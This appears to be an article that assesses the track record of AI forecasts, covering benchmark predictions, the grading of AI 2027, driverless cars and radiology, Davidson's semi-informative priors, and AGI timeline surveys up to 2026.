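A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were settled first. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

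| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% compared with 9.7%, though neither group predicted them well. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons.

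A simple formula that extended existing trends did better than the typical individual in either group, and at least as well as the median forecast of all participants. But this comparison covered all the subjects, and many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The formula would not necessarily have predicted the jump on MATH.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

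Forecasts made after these surprises have been more accurate. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results.

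| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55%, soon updated to 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
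| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The largest error was in revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. This was partly the organisers' fault, because their starting figure used an old number for OpenAI and should have been about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

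The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

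That is probably true, but this result is weak evidence for it. A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five problems and 14% is about two, a difference of about three problems. If GPT-5.2 could solve a third of such problems on average, its score on a random set of 15 would typically vary by about 12 percentage points. Later sets may also be harder or easier than the one it took.

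In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

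In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. He suggests that what the leaders promised in six months took between six and 18 months, which at the upper end is only a year late but three times as long as promised.

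### Grading *AI 2027*

Some forecasts from the same period predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within three years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's first year. For each numerical prediction, it calculated how fast progress had been relative to the prediction, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule.

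The combined figure was about 0.65 of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

Other measures were closer to schedule:

- OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
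- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Computing power grew mostly as predicted, though probably not for the largest single training run.

Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 0.66 times as fast as predicted in a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as predicted by the model behind the graph.

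The combined figure also depends on how the group averaged. It first averaged within each category, such as revenue or benchmarks, and then across categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 0.75 and their median is 0.84, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, which the group considers less important. All of these figures are below 1, so progress was slower than in the scenario whichever one is used. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research was also behind the scenario, but mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

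The group assessed its own work, but it published the calculations and did not grade itself leniently. *AI 2027* also described unusually fast progress. Progress at two thirds of that pace was still faster than the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

Two predictions about the use of AI were much less accurate. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021 nearly all of those rides still had human drivers, and Lyft sold its self-driving division. Elon Musk said in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but there were none.

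Driverless taxis now exist. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported in early 2026 that it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. But Lyft alone provides more than ten million rides a week. Zimmer correctly predicted that the technology would work, but it has not replaced drivers as soon as he expected.

AI researchers made a similar mistake about trucks, though they were asked only about feasibility. In 2016 they expected AI to be able to drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person by about 2027. Grace and colleagues found that the dates by which researchers expected AI to be able to do the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants were all later in 2023 than in 2016.

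The other well-known case is a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks. He told a conference in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists at interpreting medical scans within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record, although regulators had by then approved hundreds of AI products for the field.

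AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, marks this one as missed. Hinton's advice was bad, because a hospital that followed it would now be short of doctors. His claim about the technology is harder to grade. Some programs match radiologists at finding particular problems in particular kinds of scan, but a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong, compare it with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he had been right about the direction, but not the timing.

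### Do test scores come early and practical uses late?

These cases suggest that AI passes tests sooner than forecasters expect but takes longer than they expect to change how people work. This makes sense because a benchmark record takes only one success by the best of many models, and developers can aim at it directly. A driverless taxi service needs several things at once, including reliable software, affordable cars, permission from regulators and passengers who trust it. Like brain emulation, it can't happen until the last of its requirements is met, so someone who looked only at the software would be far too confident.

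The experts in the 2022 tournament made the same error outside AI. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

However, the evidence for the pattern in AI is mixed. AI revenue, one of the best measures of whether people find AI useful, grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He thinks AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way. But revenue growth isn't conclusive, because a company can pay for AI without replacing any workers or even getting much done with it.

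Test scores have not always risen faster than forecast. The forecasts for 2025 were nearly right on average, and those in both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey were too high on SWE-bench Verified. The starting score also limits how wrong a forecast can be. When the best model scored 7% on MATH, a forecast of 13% could have been at most 13 points too high but 87 points too low. A forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified had much more room to be too high. The large surprises of 2021 and 2022 came on tests where forecasts could be far too low but not far too high.

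The predictions about driverless cars and radiology are also not a fair sample of predictions about the use of AI, since people remember them because they failed. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that hundreds of millions of people would soon be talking to chatbots would have been right, but people don't use correct predictions like that one as cautionary examples.

A narrower version of the pattern fits the evidence better. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in writing, programming and mathematics, especially in 2021 and 2022. They have often overestimated progress in robots, vehicles and automating jobs where mistakes can injure somebody. They have underestimated revenue from software that people can simply start using, such as chatbots and coding assistants.

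### Why there is no single base rate

Two records of AI predictions show different success rates. AI Forecast Ledger lists 11 of the "loudest" public forecasts. By September 2026, five had been settled, and only one of those had come true (20%). State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as correct (48%), 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Giving half credit for the partly correct ones raises the rate to 57%.

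These rates differ mainly because the predictions do. Famous forecasts tend to be extreme, and people record them for that reason, which is why histories of AI include Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The review's editors had to make ten predictions every year, even when they had nothing startling to say, so theirs are more ordinary. They also graded their own predictions. Five cases are also too few to support any rate. If one prediction in five came true, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

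The verdict on a prediction also depends on who grades it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems would "function more like employees" in the same year, and the AI Futures Project judged that fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible, since programmers handed large tasks to AI agents that year while most other workers did not.

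A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on how unsettled predictions are counted. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. Three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. Counting "on track" as correct gives the essay three right out of four, while counting only settled predictions leaves just the one that was wrong.

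A simple success rate also doesn't measure how confident the forecaster was. Suppose one person makes ten predictions at 30% and three come true, while another makes ten at 90% and six come true. The second has twice the success rate but was overconfident, while the first was perfectly calibrated. By 2023, for example, AI had done fewer than a third of the tasks in the 2016 survey, but that was about what the researchers had expected.

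Finally, the rate changes over time. Researchers who answered Grace's questions in 2016 got the overall pace about right, but those who answered the same questions in 2022 expected much slower progress than occurred. Forecasters in 2021 predicted far too low a score on MATH, while those who predicted FrontierMath scores in early 2025 were off by less than a point. An average of all these results would describe none of the groups. Somebody who wants a base rate for a new prediction has to choose past cases with a similar type of claim, period and level of confidence, which usually leaves only a few.

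## How much past failures should change a forecast made today

Since close comparisons are so scarce, people often judge new AGI forecasts by a more general argument:

1. People have confidently predicted AGI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was wrong.
2. Today's forecasters choose their dates in much the same way.
3. Their forecasts therefore deserve a discount, and AGI is probably much further away than they claim.

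Muehlhauser had come across this argument, which is partly why he went back to the old forecasts in 2016.

The failures are real, but the 1972 poll showed that Simon, Minsky and Good were not typical of their colleagues. The list of failures can also include only dates that were too early, since AGI has not yet arrived.

Hardly anyone now expects to reach AGI by copying a brain, but some recent forecasts still combine a measurable trend with a guessed threshold, as Moravec's did. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's measurements of the coding tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective computation AI would need to replace a company's programmers. This is an improvement because coding ability is closer to AGI than chip speed is, but nobody has measured the threshold in either case.

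The argument's conclusion also conflates two claims. If forecasters have a poor record, their dates deserve less weight, but that doesn't mean AGI is further away.

### When a forecast carries no information

Suppose that somebody gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within twenty years, and then hears experts announce that it is twenty years away. How much she should change her mind depends on how often experts would say this if AGI really were that close, and how often they would say it if AGI were not. If the answer is 80% of the time in both cases, her new estimate is

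0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.3,

so she stays at 30%. To go below that, she would need a reason to think experts say "twenty years" more often when AGI is far away than when it is near. A list of failed predictions doesn't give her one. (The announcement might count against a much earlier date, since experts who could see AGI coming would presumably say "five years".)

The failures are still useful to her, because they show how often experts say "twenty years" when AGI is not near. If they do so 90% of the time, then even if they were certain to say it when AGI was near, hearing it would raise her estimate that AGI is near only from 30% to 32%. A long run of false predictions is therefore a reason to give the next one almost no weight, but not a reason to lower her original estimate.

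### Davidson's estimate without any knowledge of AI

She still needs some other source for the 30%. Davidson (2021) tried to provide one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

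He began with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Each year of research counts as one attempt, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. If all values of that chance seem equally likely at the start, then after n failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

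That rule is far too optimistic. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a smaller probability, p, which he chose by looking at other ambitious projects. The chance in the next year then becomes

1 / (n + 1/p).

His central value for p was 1/300. By 2026 there had been 70 years without AGI, so the chance in the next year is 1/(70 + 300) = 1/370, or about 0.27%. It falls slightly with each further failure, to 1/371, then 1/372 and so on. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

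(369/370) × (370/371) × … × (378/379) = 369/379 ≈ 97.4%,

which leaves AGI about a 2.6% chance of arriving within ten years. Other values of p give very different answers.

| Chance of success in the first year (p) | Chance within ten years, in 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

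Seventy years of failure should greatly change a forecaster's mind only if she originally expected quick success. Davidson therefore rejected the argument that AGI must be unlikely soon because people have tried for so long. In his model, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% does so mainly because of a low initial estimate. She must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures are a better argument against very short timelines.

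The formula also depends on a judgement about how firmly to hold the initial estimate. Davidson considered a version that counts each failed year twice, which lowers the ten-year chance only from 2.6% to 2.2%.

### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson looked at four reference classes:

- **Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a p of 1/300. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50.
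- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** If there have been only two, p should be below about 1/130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of settling an open one in the next year.
- **Other technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020.** If p were above 1/100 for all of them, the world should expect more breakthroughs each decade than seems believable.

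The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson thought they resembled AGI least. He called all four arguments fairly weak and accepted any value from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for p, the chance of AGI in the first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, mistakenly gives his best guess for p as 4%, which is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036.

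A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide objected that AI research never had a clear "first trial", so assigning it a probability is meaningless and the method is useless. The objection is fair if p has to describe what happened in 1956. But p can also express a belief about a longer period, such as "a 25% chance within a century", which people can sensibly argue about.

A model with a constant yearly chance of success also doesn't describe research very well. Davidson tested another model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. It gave a much lower chance of AGI in the early years, but after about fifty years the two models agreed to within a factor of two, because by then, as far as the isolated observer knows, only one step might remain.

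### Years, researchers or computation

Counting each calendar year without AGI as one failed attempt gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Muehlhauser reported in 2016 that, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, companies had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. If effort matters more than time, most of the failed years should count for very little in a forecast.

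Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of an attempt, a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI and a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many attempts. For example, the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while research in general had grown by 4.3%.

| What counts as an attempt | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
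|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The percentages are the chance of AGI by 2036. The last column ignores failures before 2000, roughly when Davidson thought a computer comparable to the brain became affordable. This is a more modest use of brain-compute estimates than Moravec's. They can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, but if computers were too slow before 2000, earlier failures are little evidence of how hard AGI is.

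Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced his central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Less generous choices gave 1% for 2036, and more generous ones gave 18%. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%. The 4.6% figure is now the relevant one for anyone who thinks AGI does not exist yet.

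One of Davidson's assumptions about computation is already out of date. In the more cautious of two scenarios, developers would spend $100 million on the largest training run by 2036, and each dollar would buy 100 times as much computation as in 2020. That run would use about 2,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's. At the growth rate Alexander gave for physical computation, 3.6 times a year, developers would reach that size in about six years, by 2026 instead of 2036. If attempts are counted by computation, researchers have failed far more often than Davidson expected, but they are also making more attempts each year.

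### What the method ignores

Davidson deliberately gave the isolated observer no information about what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving, how much computation AGI might need, or what researchers believe. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but a reader in 2026 might think it makes them too low.

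The method is also insensitive to the definition of AGI. Making the goal slightly easier should raise p, but nobody can judge p finely enough to say by how much. The method doesn't suit a forecaster who is confident that AGI will exist by a certain date, or once a certain amount of computation is available, as in Cotra's model. Davidson meant his result as a starting point for people to adjust for everything else they knew.

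If someone starts from the 2.6% chance within ten years and thinks the abilities of current AI are ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off, her estimate rises to about 21%. With a ratio of three, it rises to about 7.5%, and with a ratio of a hundred, to about 73%. Nobody has a way to measure this ratio, so people who agree about the past can still disagree widely about the next decade.

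### The case for current evidence, and the reply

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) describes how dismissing AI forecasts misled him. In 2015, as a journalist, he went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can. He was surprised that many of them were worried about powerful AI, and wrote an article arguing that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from helping the poor. He had reasoned that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. Eleven years later, he thinks these institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or not trying very hard.

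He now gives more weight to the people he had dismissed. He writes that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, predicted 2025 very accurately and erred mostly by underestimating revenue. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and actual investment was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

This is good evidence that the group understood where AI was heading. It is weaker evidence for any AGI date, because someone can be right about next year's spending and wrong about what it will achieve. Matthews also picked this group after it had turned out to be right, and he mentions another group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculation went badly wrong. He now works for Coefficient Giving, the funder behind Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. He is still extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will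 grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses the idea outright.

Sceptics can reply that earlier optimists also thought their evidence was special. Simon had programs that proved theorems, Moravec had decades of steady improvement in computers, and Markram had a simulated piece of cortex that behaved somewhat like real cortex. Their evidence was real, but they overestimated how much it showed about their goals. A program that proved geometry theorems seemed to be a large step towards general intelligence, but people could write one decades before anyone came close to general intelligence.

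Past failures are most useful here as a reason to suspect that a factor that feels like ten may really be three, and to lower the estimate accordingly. They don't justify setting the factor at one, because that would ignore the difference between a program that proves simple theorems and one that does a programmer's work for hours.

Current evidence can also support a longer timeline. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted no HLMI within ten years, partly because AI systems then lacked so many of the abilities HLMI seemed to require. His prediction was correct by his own definition of HLMI, which includes physical jobs.

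He was also discouraged that when he changed someone's mind about one part of the reasoning, such as the importance of past failures, their date for AGI rarely moved. He suspected that people's stated reasons often hadn't produced their dates, and that this might be true of him too.

### How little the old forecasts can teach

A good record of long-range forecasts in other fields might show how much to discount a forecast made today. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new study, but found it hard to learn much from any of them.

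Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 somebody predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a phrase that could mean anything from a chess program to AGI. In contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to judge. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics.

The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. Their forecasts usually can't be compared with those of a simple baseline method, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have gone back to check even the most prominent studies.

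The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a long study of political and economic forecasts. Some of his questions looked 25 years ahead, but most of the "long-term" ones in the results he published in 2005 covered only three to five years. People often cite the study as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed.

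Some of the 25-year results came out in 2023. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) reports that experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect, on things that change slowly. If such changes happen 7.5% of the time, a person who answers 7.5% to every question also scores 0.07, so the experts' score is little evidence of how well anyone can predict a new technology.

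Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, also explains why a good record can mislead. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, then until it happens, people who give it no chance will have better scores than people who correctly say 2%. Assuming AGI doesn't exist yet, someone who has predicted every January since 1956 that it won't arrive that year has always been right, but she would have the same record whether AGI was one year away or a thousand.

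Muehlhauser thought the evidence was too poor to tell whether long-range forecasting is possible. His organisation planned to keep making numerical forecasts so that it could eventually check their accuracy.

### What forecasters do differently now

Some current forecasts avoid several of these faults. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel will answer questions about AI over three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Its members give probabilities and the institute repeats some questions, so outsiders can see how sure the panellists are and how their answers change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The institute corrected its report after outside critics found an error in how it had presented one question, which asked panellists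 to predict other people's judgement.

Forecasters also try to find out exactly where they disagree. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much progress would speed up given several hypothetical results from tests of how well AI can do AI research. If two people make the same prediction for a given result, they disagree only about which result will occur, which a test can eventually settle; otherwise, they disagree about how much that result would speed up progress.

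The AI Futures Project publishes its model and intends to update its forecasts regularly. Its mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. The project also said it had become somewhat more confident because its evidence and modelling had improved.

Published revisions show how forecasters change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters, because a group's average can change just because different people answer. In 2023 and 2024, these forecasters moved their dates earlier. In 2025, everyone who changed their dates except Benjamin Todd moved them later, including three researchers at the AI Futures Project. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier again.

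*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a perfectly rational forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to move her date earlier next year, she has a reason to move it now. When a group of forecasters revise their dates in the same direction, they may be adjusting too slowly, or they may all be reacting to the same news, in which case their revisions are not separate pieces of evidence.

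### The forecasts of 2026

The latest forecasts still differ by more than twenty years. The table includes the most recent round of the AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026 but based on answers from 2024, and two questions from Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions.

| Forecast | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes several tests, including a maths exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
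| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A system that passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

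The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the experts' overall forecasts would be. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Someone who gave that answer and the median date of 2050 would think AGI had a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so her overall median would be later than 2050.

Different definitions of AGI explain part of the spread in dates. The two Metaculus questions attracted similar numbers of forecasters, yet their dates are four years apart, presumably because one set of tests is harder. A system could also pass every Metaculus test and still be worse than a good lawyer or engineer, so it makes sense that the institute's dates are later. Sempere mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI.

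The AI Futures Project's model predicts something narrower still, an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It could exist years before AI can do every other office job, so an early date for the Automated Coder is compatible with a much later date for AGI.

But definitions can't explain why the AI Impacts survey gives a date eight years earlier than the institute's panel does. HLMI includes physical work, while the panel's definition of AGI leaves out mainly physical occupations, so HLMI should come later. Some of the difference may come from the panel's question, which asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, since agreement could take time. The rest probably comes from who answered and how the questions were asked.

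These surveys are some evidence against the complaint that AGI is always the same distance away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The most-cited researchers surveyed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2050, the same as the institute's experts in 2026. The groups and definitions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the typical expert date did not move later over those 13 years.
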